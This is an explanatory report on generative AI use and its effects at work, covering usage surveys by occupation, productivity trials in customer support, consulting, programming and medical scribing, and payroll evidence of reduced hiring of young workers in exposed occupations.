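The national rate of 45 percent can be used to estimate AI use among physical and service workers. Management, professional and office support occupations account for about 55 percent of workers in the government's household survey. If 60 percent of those workers use AI, an assumed figure between the rates for managers and clerks, they contribute 33 of the 45 percentage points in the national rate. The other 12 points come from the remaining 45 percent of workers, which makes their rate about 27 percent. That estimate falls to 21 percent if the assumed figure is 65 percent and rises to 33 percent if it is 55 percent. The remaining workers include salespeople, some of whom do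 desk work, so the rate for physical and service workers alone may be slightly lower.

The rates for single occupations vary widely around that average. About 15 percent of stockers and order fillers use AI for work, 14 percent of janitors, 11 percent of fast food workers and 10 percent of painters. Other manual occupations report surprisingly high use:

- computer and office machine repairers, 75.7 percent
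- construction equipment operators, 60.7 percent
- shuttle drivers and chauffeurs, 55.9 percent
- laundry and dry-cleaning workers, 49.0 percent

Equitable Growth attributes such cases to the information-gathering, planning and communication in these jobs, and to the freedom some workers have to decide how to do them. This is convincing for repairers, who have to diagnose faults in machines they may never have seen, but less so for laundry workers. An occupation needs only 20 respondents to enter the rankings, and with 20 respondents a rate near 50 percent has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. A list of the most surprising cases among hundreds of occupations will also tend to pick out rates that are high by chance.

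The same caution applies to the tasks with the lowest reported use. No respondent reported using generative AI to drive a truck to a work site, collect specimens from patients, prepare treatment areas or present a menu to customers. Chatbots can't do these tasks, but for any task with only 20 observations, a true usage rate of up to 14 percent could still produce no users. Some zeros are hard to take literally, such as the one for recording service or repair activities, which is paperwork that chatbots handle well.

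Occupations differ more in the share of working hours assisted by generative AI than in the share of workers who use it. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) estimates that the tools assisted 15.1 percent of working time for computer and mathematical workers in the second quarter of 2026, 4.6 percent for production workers and 0.8 percent for building cleaning and maintenance workers. Averaged over users and non-users, that is about six hours of a 40-hour week for the first group, under two hours for the second and about 19 minutes for the third. Production work includes quality inspection and programming computer-controlled machines, which may account for much of its total.

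Gallup's industry figures count everyone in an industry, so they look higher for some of these workers. In August 2025, 38 percent of employees in manufacturing, 37 percent in healthcare and 33 percent in retail used AI at least a few times a year. The manufacturing figure includes accountants as well as welders. By August 2026, daily use was 44 percent in technology, 29 percent in finance, and between 8 and 17 percent in the seven industries with the lowest use.

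### Why firms report less use than workers do

About 18 percent of American firms had adopted AI at the end of 2025, according to Census Bureau data in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026), a Federal Reserve note. In November 2025, about 41 percent of workers reported using generative AI for their jobs. The Atlanta Fed's survey of senior executives implies that 78 percent of the labor force works at firms that have adopted AI, according to TechInformed's account of the note.

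All three figures can be true at once. In a hypothetical town with ten employers and 200 workers, two large companies employ 156 people and eight small shops employ the other 44. Both companies have adopted AI, the shops haven't, and 82 of the companies' workers use it. Then 20 percent of firms have adopted AI, 78 percent of workers are at those firms, and 41 percent of workers use it. Most of the gap between the surveys could come from such differences in what they count, since small firms are numerous and employ few people each.

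Allen also lists differences in wording, in how much use respondents think is worth reporting, in what they know, and in their wish to look up to date. A manager may not know that an employee drafts letters with AI on a phone, or may not count that as the firm's use. Gallup's August 2026 figures show the same gap among employees, with 53 percent using AI at work but only 49 percent saying their organization had integrated it. So at least 4 percent of employees use AI at a workplace that, as far as they know, has not adopted it. The true share is larger, because many people whose employers have integrated AI don't use it.

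Employees are also an unreliable source on whether their employers have adopted AI. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 26 percent of non-managerial employees did not know whether their organization had implemented AI, compared with 7 percent of leaders, according to HR Grapevine (2025). Frontline, onsite and part-time workers were among the least certain. Gallup's page at one point describes the 49 percent as a share of organizations, but it is a share of employees.

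The Census Bureau's 18 percent figure is already old. Gowder reports from the same note that over 20 percent of firms expected to use AI in the first half of 2026. The Bureau also changed its method in late 2025, so the 18 percent is not a direct continuation of the 68 percent growth it had measured in the year to September.

European data suggest that worker and firm surveys track the same thing even when they report different levels of AI use. *From Exposure to Adoption* compares the share of workers using AI in the 2024 European Working Conditions Survey with the share of enterprises using it, across 303 combinations of industry and country, and finds a correlation of 0.86. The European question is broader than the American one, covering AI that "simplifies complex mental tasks or makes recommendations", though its examples point respondents toward language models.

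### What chat records can show

AI companies have far more usage data than any survey, and their records show what people ask for. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab uses Anthropic's records to separate automation from augmentation, which isn't possible with a survey that asks only whether people use AI.

The chat records are much less useful for identifying who uses AI. The share of chats about a task depends on how common the task is in the economy, what fraction of the people who do it use AI, and how many chats each user has about it. Suppose 100 people write reports and 100 write code. Half of the report writers use AI for one chat each, and a tenth of the coders use it for ten chats each. The platform records 50 chats about reports and 100 about code, even though the report writers are five times as likely to use AI. The records also leave out people who never use AI.

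The companies also have to guess the occupation behind each chat. If an economics professor asks for help with a dataset, O*NET would place that under researching topics in one's field, but a classifier that sees only the conversation will probably label it data analysis, which is not on the professor's task list. The mismatch can be large for editing written materials, which accounts for more than 15 percent of chats in OpenAI's ChatGPT data, although only 2.4 percent of workers are in occupations whose O*NET list includes it. In Anthropic's data, the largest activity is designing computer systems, at 16.7 percent. These figures don't measure the share of users who are editors or programmers.

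Bick and colleagues compared their survey with records from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The correlation between the survey's task shares and each company's was between 0.10 and 0.34, and the correlations between companies were little higher, at 0.08 to 0.38. Most of the disagreement comes from a few broad activities. Ten of the 332 activities account for 46 to 61 percent of use in the companies' data, compared with 22 percent in the survey. When activities are ranked by use, the correlations between companies rise to between 0.62 and 0.69, so the companies' data differ mainly in how much use the biggest activities account for.

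The survey may be wrong where it disagrees with the companies' chat records. It shows workers only the ten most important tasks of their occupation, so they cannot report using AI for anything else. A lawyer who has AI polish a contract will tick the contract task, and the survey won't record the editing. The chat records are probably the better source on what the tools do in a conversation. Kemp reports in *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* that employees most often use AI for writing, research and problem-solving, which fits those records. The survey is much better for finding out which workers use the tools.

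The OpenAI and Anthropic samples in this comparison also excluded employer-provided accounts, and so left out a large part of paid work. Both companies have since released data on business customers.

### Why people don't use it

For cleaners, drivers and cooks, the main barrier is that most of their tasks don't involve text or images. Lacking a computer is a smaller obstacle in a country where most workers carry a phone, though a phone is little help when the work takes both hands. Retail and frontline workers who do use AI often rely on personal devices or improvised tools instead of their employer's systems, according to *AI Use at Work Slows Even as Power Users Lean In*. Lacking an internet connection matters much more in poor countries, as the ILO's figures for Mali showed.

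Rules and liability limit the use of generative AI with sensitive records. Only 14.6 percent of workers who prepare health or medical documents use it for that task, and only 4.9 percent of those who prescribe treatments do. Workers have good reason to fear exposing a patient's file, so urging them to be bolder won't solve the problem. Approved software that protects privacy could raise these figures quickly.

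Managers also affect how often employees use AI, though it is hard to say how much. In organizations that have adopted AI, 36 percent of employees strongly agree that their manager supports its use, and these employees are 1.7 times as likely as others to use it at least a few times a week. Gallup calls such support the strongest driver of adoption. But managers are also more likely to encourage AI in teams where it is plainly useful, so encouragement alone would probably have a smaller effect.

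Among employees who have access to AI but do not use it, 46 percent say they prefer to keep working as they do now, according to AlgeriaTech's report of a Gallup analysis. Part of that preference may come from inexperience. Bick and colleagues found that current users who had started at least six months earlier used AI for 0.4 more tasks than newer users in similar jobs, or about 9 percent of the 4.7 tasks an average worker performs. Early starters may be keener on AI, so the researchers also looked at people whose other tasks are ones that many workers do with AI. Those people were more likely to use it for the remaining task too. A 10-point rise in use on their other tasks went with a rise of 5 to 7 points on that one.

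This supports the idea that learning carries over from one task to another, but the evidence depends on comparing people within broad occupational groups. People in the same narrow occupation have task lists too similar for the test to work, while people in the same broad group may differ in ways that affect both their tasks and their interest in new software. If the learning effect is real, use should keep deepening among office workers even if the tools stop improving. Cleaners would still have little use for a chatbot at work, even if they learned to use one at home.

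## In which jobs have the tools been shown to raise productivity?

Surveys show that nearly half of American workers use generative AI for their jobs, but not whether it makes them more productive. The best evidence comes from trials in which a researcher or employer gives the tool to randomly chosen workers and compares their output with that of the rest. Random choice matters because keen and capable people tend to take up new software first, and they might have been more productive anyway.

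Tests of what AI can do don't measure whether it makes workers more productive. In OpenAI's GDPval, experienced professionals compare a model's finished work with a person's on the same assignment. *Evaluating LLMs' Effectiveness on Real-World Consumer Device Repair Questions* (2026) graded language models' answers to 991 questions from Reddit forums on phone repair, computer repair and data recovery. A good answer about a dead charging port won't speed up a technician who already knew it, and a model that is often wrong may still help someone who can spot the mistakes. Only an experiment with workers can measure either effect.

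Some trials measure the time a task takes and others measure output, so their percentages cannot be compared directly. A 40 percent cut in time per task raises output per hour by 67 percent, and a 50 percent cut doubles it.

### Customer support

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), one of the earliest studies in a real workplace, followed 5,172 technical support chat agents at a large seller of business software. An assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-3 suggested replies during each chat, which the agent could send, edit or ignore. The company introduced it to different agents at different times, so the economists could compare agents who had it with agents still waiting for it. Agents with the assistant resolved 15 percent more issues per hour. They finished each chat sooner, handled more chats per hour and resolved a slightly larger share of them. Among newer agents,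 fewer of those with the assistant quit.

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports much smaller effects from a randomized trial at the Chinese company Alibaba. For four weeks in early 2024, Alibaba gave an AI assistant to about half of 5,940 recently hired customer service agents on its shopping site Taobao. The assistant suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. On average, access cut the time to identify the problem by 7.9 percent, or about three seconds, and the length of the chat by 1.1 percent, or about five seconds. Customers gave slightly better ratings but came back with the same problem about as often as before.

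Agents used the suggestions in fewer than a third of their chats, which partly explains why the effect was small. Ni and colleagues estimate that using them in every chat would shorten chats by 4.1 percent, or about 19 seconds. The rest of a chat can involve waiting for a seller to answer or a refund to go through, and an assistant that writes messages can't shorten those waits. Agents also handled nearly three chats at once, so a shorter chat does not free the same amount of the agent's time. The 1.1 percent and the 15 percent therefore measure different things, and the gap between the two companies is probably smaller than it looks.

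Later in 2024 Alibaba tried automation instead of assistance. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 17-day trial with 647 workers and 680,676 chats. An AI agent handled standard requests from start to finish, and workers in the treatment group monitored it and stepped in when it failed. These chats, which made up less than a tenth of the total, got shorter, but customers rated them substantially lower. Workers could rescue a chat when the problem was too hard for the software, but they did much worse once the customer was already annoyed, partly because they put in less effort and sent fewer messages. Across all chats, service got faster without a material change in quality.

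### Writing, consulting and law

In early 2023, Noy and Zhang recruited 453 college-educated professionals online, including marketers, grant writers, managers and data analysts, for *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. Each wrote two short pieces typical of their occupation, such as a press release or a delicate email. A random half got access to ChatGPT before the second piece. The group with ChatGPT took 40 percent less time on it than the control group, which averaged 27 minutes. Experienced professionals who did not know who had used AI graded the ChatGPT group's work 18 percent higher.

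The participants added little to what the chatbot wrote. A third of the treated group said they had submitted its text unedited, and most of the others spent a couple of minutes at most on editing. Participants who edited for longer did not get better grades, and edited pieces scored no higher on average than raw ChatGPT output. The assignments required neither precise facts nor knowledge of a particular company, so Noy and Zhang expected smaller gains in real jobs. In a survey two weeks later, about a third of those not using ChatGPT at work said it was no use in their job, mostly because it lacked information about their customers or products.

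In the best-known trial with consultants, GPT-4 improved results on one task and worsened them on another. Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, and Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) describes the results. On an exercise in developing and marketing a new product, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2 percent more subtasks, worked about 25 percent faster and produced work that graders rated about 32 percent better. On a case about brand strategy, the right answer depended on a clue in interview notes that contradicted the impression from a spreadsheet, and GPT-4 tended to miss the clue. Consultants without AI got the answer right 84.5 percent of the time, compared with 70.6 percent for those with GPT-4 and 60 percent for those who also had a short lesson in writing prompts.

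The researchers call this a "jagged frontier" because a model can do well on one task and badly on another that looks equally hard to a person. Current models would probably find the clue in that case, but users can still make the consultants' mistake of following a well-written wrong answer when nothing signals that it is wrong.

There is less evidence from law. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an experiment by Choi and Schwarcz in which AI helped law students on an exam, with most of the improvement among the weaker ones. An exam has no client and no opposing lawyer checking for invented citations, so the result is better evidence about legal writing than about legal practice.

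Two newer studies extend the evidence to other office work. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and Galiani (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, gave 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 a business problem to solve, with or without an assistant. The assistant improved performance at every level of education, and most among less educated people. Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Firm Productivity*, ran field experiments on a cross-border shopping platform, which added generative AI to seven of the processes its customers see. Sales rose by between 0 and 16.3 percent, depending on how much the tool improved on what the firm already did. These gains were in the firm's output, and employees did not need to work any faster to produce them.

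### Programming

Programmers have taken part in more kinds of trial than most workers, and the results range from a halving of working time to a slowdown. In the earliest trial, Peng and colleagues gave software engineers a small, self-contained exercise, writing a basic web server. Some of them used GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the programmer types (result reported in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, 2026). Paradis, Grey and colleagues gave 96 Google engineers a more realistic task, a complex one of the kind large companies have (*How much does AI impact development speed?*, 2024). *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* pooled three trials in which Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed large company gave Copilot-style suggestions to a randomly chosen part of their staff and counted the tasks completed.

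For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked 16 developers to list tasks they planned to do on well-known software projects they regularly contributed to. Each task was then randomly assigned to be done with or without access to AI. METR (2026) repeated the experiment, starting in August 2025, with 10 of the same developers and 47 new ones. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) examined Microsoft's introduction of agents that carry out programming work semi-independently, but without random assignment.

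| Study | Who did what | Reported result | Implied change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* | Engineers, one short exercise | 56% less time | +127% |
| Paradis and colleagues | 96 Google engineers, one complex task | about 21% less time | +27% |
| *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* | 4,867 developers, everyday work | 26% more tasks | +26% |
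| *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* | 16 experienced developers, 246 tasks in their own projects | 19% more time | −16% |
| METR, returning developers | 10 of the same people, late 2025 onward | 18% less time | +22% |
| METR, new developers | 47 people, late 2025 onward | 4% less time | +4% |
| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | Microsoft engineers, January to April 2026 | 24% more merged changes | +24% |

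Most of these figures have wide margins of error. The 26 percent estimate has a standard error of 10.3 points, so the true figure could plausibly be from 6 to 46 percent. The largest gain comes from the exercise least like a programmer's job, in which the code was short, generic and new to everyone.

In METR's first trial, by contrast, AI increased the time developers took by 19 percent. They were working on large, mature projects they knew intimately. Before starting, they forecast that AI would cut their time by 24 percent, and afterward they believed it had cut it by 20 percent. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) lists some likely reasons for the slowdown. The developers accepted less than 44 percent of the code the AI generated, spent 9 percent of their time cleaning it up, and worked with an early agent of limited ability. A trial of 16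 people can't show that AI slowed programmers in general, but it does show that skilled workers can be wrong about whether AI saves them time. That is a reason to distrust figures based on workers' own estimates of the time they save.

The follow-up suggests that the slowdown is gone, though neither of its estimates is statistically distinguishable from zero. METR calls the data unreliable because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part if they had to do half their work without it. Between 30 and 50 percent of the participants held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one avoided tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but two with AI. Leaving out such tasks removes the largest gains from the average. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably drove more people away. Some participants ran several agents at once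 and couldn't say how long any one task had taken. METR thinks the true gain is likely larger than the measured one.

It is hard to say how much larger. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent said AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question, and 3 times as fast. Looking back, respondents judged that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. At about that time, the developers METR studied were working more slowly with AI but felt faster. METR's own staff, who know about that result, gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey.

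Murphy-Hill and colleagues counted merged pull requests, which are changes to a program that coworkers have accepted, instead of relying on self-reports. They studied Microsoft engineers who used Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI in the second week of January 2026, and used the output of non-users to estimate how many pull requests those engineers would have merged without the tools. The actual number was 24 percent higher. The gap did not fade significantly over four months, and the same calculation with a false starting date in October 2025 showed no effect. The engineers had already had other AI coding tools for years, so the 24 percent is in addition to any gains from those.

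The main doubt is whether early adopters would have merged more changes that spring even without the tools. The researchers' second method compares each engineer's weeks with one another, and finds 15 percent more merged changes in weeks with three days of use and 50 percent more in weeks with five or more. These differences probably overstate the tools' effect, because an engineer who is on leave or in meetings for most of a week will both use the tools less and merge less. Counting merged changes also gives small changes the same weight as large ones and does not measure their value. All three researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells one of the two tools. Even so, a gain of very roughly a quarter in the volume of code is consistent with the earlier company trials, and it would be surprising if much better tools had produced a smaller gain.

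### Doctors' notes

The best evidence on people who spend much of the day face to face with someone else comes from medicine. AI scribes record a doctor's conversation with a patient and draft the note the doctor would otherwise type. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), a trial led by Paul Lukac of UCLA Health, randomly assigned 238 physicians in 14 specialties to one of two scribes or to neither. According to 24x7, a magazine on medical equipment, physicians using the scribe Nabla cut their time per note by 41 seconds, from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds. The comparison group cut theirs by 18 seconds.

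That leaves about 23 seconds per note. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day would save less than eight minutes, or about 1.6 percent of an eight-hour day. The trial covered only one academic medical center for a short period, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. A larger study, which was not randomized but pooled data from five health systems, had a similar result. Mass General Brigham, a hospital system in Boston, reports that more than 1,800 clinicians with AI scribes saved a modest amount of documentation time compared with 6,770 clinicians without them.

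Doctors seem to value the tools for more than speed. In another randomized trial, by Afshar and colleagues, scribes reduced both exhaustion and time spent on notes without making the notes less accurate, according to Consultant360's summary. Mass General Brigham's researchers doubt that the minutes saved can explain the drop in burnout that earlier studies found. Correcting a note may be less tiring than remembering a conversation until there is time to write it down.

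Evidence for emergency rooms is weaker. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* reviews 27 sources, two of which are randomized trials. It also describes a program at two emergency departments in which human scribes cut documentation time by 36 percent. Nabla's advantage over the comparison group was about 8 percentage points, so in 2024 the software still fell well short of a human scribe.

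### Shopkeepers, farmers, drivers and technicians

Writing doctors' notes is office work, even though it is done in a clinic. Very few trials have tested generative AI in other physical and in-person service work, and trials with cleaners, cooks, builders and home health aides are rare if they exist at all.

A randomized trial gave some of 640 small-business owners in Kenya a GPT-4 business adviser on WhatsApp. On average, the adviser had no detectable effect on business performance. To benefit, an owner has to ask a good question, recognize the useful part of the answer, and find the money and time to act on it. A chatbot helps mainly with the steps between asking and acting.

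Much better evidence on farmers may soon be available. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* registers a trial of an advice chatbot, Farmer.Chat, in 600 Kenyan villages, with farmers' yields and incomes among the outcomes. *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* registers a trial of the same chatbot in 317 villages, and *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty* plans to test AI advice on fertilizer in 240 Nigerian villages. Registering the designs before there are any results makes a disappointing result harder to hide. For now, the available numbers come from the projects themselves. The World Bank's *Can AI give small scale producers the right advice?* mentions profit gains of "up to 4.7 times" from a tool called Virtual Agronomist, but that is the maximum among farmers who chose to sign up,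 so it is a poor guide to the average farmer's gain.

There seems to be no published trial of repair technicians working with and without a chatbot. Customer Experience Dive, a trade publication, reports that the most immediate effect of new software for field workers has been less paperwork. Its most concrete figure is that AAA Roadside Assistance reached customers five minutes sooner after adopting Salesforce's field service software. That figure comes from Salesforce, has no comparison group, and covers the whole software package, not just the AI in it.

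The evidence on driving involves an older kind of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study in which Kanazawa and co-authors examined a tool that suggests which routes have the most customers for taxi drivers. It cut the time drivers spent searching for a fare by 5 percent, and the least experienced drivers gained the most. The tool did not help with the driving itself, but it improved a decision that drivers make many times a day. Generative tools might help other manual workers in a similar way, by telling them what to do next.

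The gap exists partly because support centers and code repositories record every unit of output automatically, whereas someone would have to stand in a kitchen and count. The US Congressional Research Service's *Case Studies of How Generative Artificial Intelligence is Changing Work* identified two workplace studies, one of programmers and one of customer service agents. Researchers also choose jobs where they expect to find an effect. The average of published results therefore describes the jobs best suited to the tools and doesn't represent the whole workforce.

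### Why less experienced workers often gain more

In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study, less skilled and less experienced agents resolved 30 percent more issues per hour with the assistant, while the best agents gained little. Agents who had the assistant and two months' experience did as well as agents who had more than six months' experience but no assistant. Dell'Acqua's team found gains of 31 percent for the weaker half of the consultants and 11 percent for the stronger half. The company trials of coding assistants also found larger gains among less experienced developers.

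A simple model accounts for most of this. Suppose a worker alone would produce work of quality *q*, the AI alone would produce quality *a*, and the worker relies on the AI to a degree λ between 0 and 1. The combined quality is then (1 − λ)*q* + λ*a*, and the change due to the AI is

λ(*a* − *q*)

If the AI's work is worth 5 points out of 7 and workers rely on it for half of the result, a worker who would have scored 3 gains a point, and one who would have scored 6 loses half a point. The gain falls as the worker's own skill rises, and becomes a loss once the worker is better than the tool. The writers in Noy and Zhang's experiment come close to the extreme case of relying on the AI entirely (λ = 1). In the control group, grades on the first and second assignments had a correlation of 0.41. With ChatGPT, the correlation dropped to 0.14, because ChatGPT wrote much of everyone's text.

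In customer support, the AI assistant's suggestions came partly from the company's own best agents, since it had learned from past conversations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that weaker agents began to write more like strong ones. Some of the improvement lasted without the tool, as agents who had used it were still more productive during software failures than they had been before it arrived.

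The pattern fails when the model's assumptions are false, namely that everyone relies on the AI equally and that relying on it takes no skill. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, had participants teach themselves a technical subject with or without a language model. The gains depended on skill at getting answers out of the language model, filtering them and checking them, and neither grades nor prior knowledge predicted who gained. People good at this gained a great deal, while people bad at it gained little or did worse than without AI. Giving everyone a concept map of the subject narrowed the differences, so part of this skill is knowing what to ask about.

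At Alibaba, customer service agents in the top fifth by past customer ratings received lower ratings once they had the assistant, and more of their customers came back with the same problem. The model would predict some loss, but Ni and colleagues point to another cause. When top performers used the suggestions, they spent longer away in other chats and replied more slowly, which suggests that the tool disrupted a rhythm that had worked well. At Microsoft, both newcomers and the longest-serving engineers gained more than those in between. Some newcomers may simply have been getting used to the job, as Murphy-Hill and colleagues acknowledge. Veterans may gain because AI agents do better when someone can split a job into sensible pieces and notice when a result is wrong. As tools move from suggesting the next line of code to carrying out whole assignments, they could therefore favor experienced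 workers more than they did in the early trials.

Workers who get equal results with the tool may still differ in skill. When Cruces and colleagues gave their participants a second exercise without AI, performance still differed between education groups. An employer who sees junior staff produce senior-looking work may misjudge what they can do when the software is wrong. These trials cannot show whether such gains lead firms to hire more juniors or fewer.

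### How time saved on a task can disappear

Most experiments measure one task that suits the tool, but a job includes other tasks. If a manager spends a fifth of the week on the kind of writing that Noy and Zhang tested, and the tool saves 40 percent of that time, it frees 8 percent of the week. By the time-saving formula from the first section, the manager's output per hour can rise by about 9 percent across the whole job, compared with 67 percent on the writing alone.

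Even that assumes that nothing has to be done afterward. Suppose a report takes an hour and an AI draft saves 24 minutes. If checking the draft takes 15 minutes, the saving falls to 9. If one report in ten then goes out with an error that takes 90 minutes to fix, that adds an average of 9 minutes per report, and the saving is gone. A trial that measured only the time taken to finish the draft would still show a saving of 24 minutes. The person who fixes the error may also not be the one who saved the time, so a worker's report and a trial's results can both accurately show a gain even when the organization as a whole saves no time.

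Such drawbacks are easiest to track in code. *Agentic Much?* (2026) describes a study of open-source projects that adopted the coding tool Cursor. Output rose in the first two months, but the code became more complex and automatic checks flagged more problems. Murphy-Hill and colleagues add that the rise in output had disappeared by the third month. The gain they found at Microsoft lasted, perhaps because the tools were newer, but they could not measure whether the code was getting harder to maintain.

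Primary care gives an example without any obvious errors. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* timed clinicians in simulated visits. Typing notes took 36.3 percent of a visit without a scribe and 11.2 percent with one. If the rest of the visit had taken as long as before, visits would have been about 28 percent shorter. They were somewhat shorter on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Clinicians spent some of the saved time reviewing and editing the draft, and may have spent some talking with the patient, a benefit that visit length does not measure.

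Finally, as with the hospital short of beds in the first section, saved time raises output only if there is more work to fill it. A health system can create that work by adding appointments. The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds* quotes researchers who warn against this because more visits per clinician would take time that could have gone into better care. An economist would count the extra visits as higher productivity, but probably not the better care.

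Saved time can also bring unplanned benefits. Workers who supervised Alibaba's AI agent paid closer attention to the chats they still handled themselves and switched away from them less often. Some of Microsoft's engineers said they now attempt work they would never have started, such as splitting up an unwieldy set of software tests. A trial that times people on a fixed list of tasks doesn't measure these gains or the losses from rework.

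## Has employment changed in exposed occupations?

Payroll records and household surveys show no wave of layoffs in exposed occupations since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but they do show fewer young people getting jobs there. The productivity trials did not settle whether tools that help beginners most would lead firms to hire more beginners or fewer. So far the number of beginners has fallen, though it is harder to determine whether AI is the reason.

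### The Stanford payroll study

The most detailed evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which tracks employment month by month using records from ADP, an American payroll company whose clients employ over 26 million people. The first version appeared in August 2025, and the August 2026 revision extends the data to June 2026.

The researchers kept only firms with records for every month since January 2021, so that firms joining or leaving ADP would not be counted as hiring or firing. That left between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month. ADP matches its clients' job titles to official occupations, but about 30 percent of records have no title. The researchers filled these gaps from the same worker's other records where they could and dropped the rest. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations is 12 percent below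 its November 2022 level with this step and 8 percent below without it.

They then sorted occupations into exposure quintiles by β, using GPT-4's ratings from Eloundou and colleagues. The table lists some of the largest occupations in each quintile. Its last column shows how employment of 22- to 25-year-olds changed between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with the change in quintile 1. Those comparisons come from a smaller set of firms with records back to 2018.

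| Exposure quintile | Some of the largest occupations | Change among 22 to 25-year-olds, relative to quintile 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (least exposed) | Warehouse laborers, housekeepers, home health aides, janitors, plumbers | (baseline) |
| 2 | Nursing assistants, restaurant cooks, security guards, cashiers, electricians | +3.9 points |
| 3 | Registered nurses, retail salespersons, truck drivers, medical assistants | −1.3 points |
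| 4 | Sales and operations managers, lawyers, financial analysts, graphic designers | −14.5 points |
| 5 (most exposed) | Customer service representatives, accountants, software developers, receptionists | −17.9 points |

The margins of error are about 8 points either way, so the three lower quintiles are indistinguishable from one another, and so are the upper two. Young people's employment drops between quintiles 3 and 4 rather than declining steadily as exposure rises. The drop comes roughly where the list changes from jobs done on one's feet to desk jobs. The exposure measures also agree best about that boundary, so the study is stronger evidence about young office workers as a group than about which office jobs are worst affected.

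### How 11 and 10 percent make 19 percent

The study first finds that AI has not caused visible job losses across the economy. Employment in the whole sample grew by about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed quintile.

In a widely quoted finding, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds has fallen by about 11 percent since November 2022 in the two most exposed quintiles of occupations and risen by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the more exposed group is therefore about 19 percent lower than it would have been if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed group (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

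The 11 percent is therefore the better measure of how many jobs have gone. The 19 percent does not mean that one young office worker in five lost a job, because nearly half of the 21-point gap comes from growth in jobs such as nursing, warehouse work and cooking. That part of the gap would exist even if exposed jobs had held steady. The 19 percent is better for comparing the two groups, but it treats the less exposed jobs as a guide to what would have happened to exposed jobs without generative AI, which is open to dispute.

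The third finding is that the gap has widened, from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent by the same calculation. Earlier versions of the study led with declines of 13 and 16 percent, but those came from a statistical model that adjusted for each firm's overall hiring, so treating 13, 16 and 19 as one series would exaggerate the deterioration. The model's results have become more sensitive to how the data are processed, and the researchers now lead with the simpler comparison.

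Workers over 30 show no comparable gap. Employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the two most exposed quintiles grew by about 10 percent. Among people aged 26 to 30, employment in the most exposed quintile fell 5 to 7 points behind the least exposed, depending on the sample, and only the larger estimate is clearly different from zero.

The fall in employment among young workers in exposed jobs has little effect on total employment because the group is small. The two exposed quintiles held about 57 percent of workers aged 22 to 25 in November 2022. Employment in this group fell 11 percent, which lowered the age group's employment by about 6 percent. Growth in the other quintiles offset about 4 points of that, leaving the age group's employment down 1.9 percent. Workers of this age make up less than a tenth of the sample, so those in exposed jobs are under 6 percent of all workers, and losing 11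 percent of them lowers total employment by about 0.6 percent at most. Ordinary employment growth over three and a half years easily hides a change of that size.

### Fewer hires, no extra departures

Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured how often workers join and leave firms, and found that the fall in young workers' employment in highly exposed occupations came from reduced hiring. Since 2022, both rates have fallen at every age and exposure level. Young workers in highly exposed jobs became less likely to leave, by at least as much as young workers in jobs with little exposure, whereas layoffs would have raised their departure rate. Their hiring rate, however, fell further than that of their less exposed peers.

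A modest cut in hiring can quickly reduce the number of employees aged 22 to 25, since nobody stays in that age group for more than four years. If a company hires ten 22-year-olds every year and all of them stay, it has 40 employees aged 22 to 25. If it starts hiring eight a year instead, it will have 38 after one year and 32 after four, a 20 percent fall with no dismissals. The number of older employees won't fall until the smaller intakes turn 26. The gap among 26 to 30-year-olds might be an early sign of this, but it is still too uncertain to tell.

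Slower hiring also harms different people than layoffs do. Statistics can count the accountants and programmers a firm dismisses, but when a firm doesn't replace a junior accountant who left, the person it would have hired was never an accountant, may not know the job would have existed, and may already be working elsewhere. The study also cites work on California by Hyman and co-authors, who found suggestive signs of higher layoff rates among exposed workers with college degrees.

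### Automation, augmentation and pay

The fifth finding concerns how people use AI in different occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues took Anthropic's figures for automation and augmentation in Claude conversations and compared occupations on both measures and on overall use at the same time. For each standard deviation of extra automation, a typical difference between occupations, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 10 percent more. The figure was about 4 percent at ages 26 to 30 and close to zero past 40. Augmentation had no clear relation to young people's employment and was associated with 1.5 to 2.4 percent higher employment among workers over 40.

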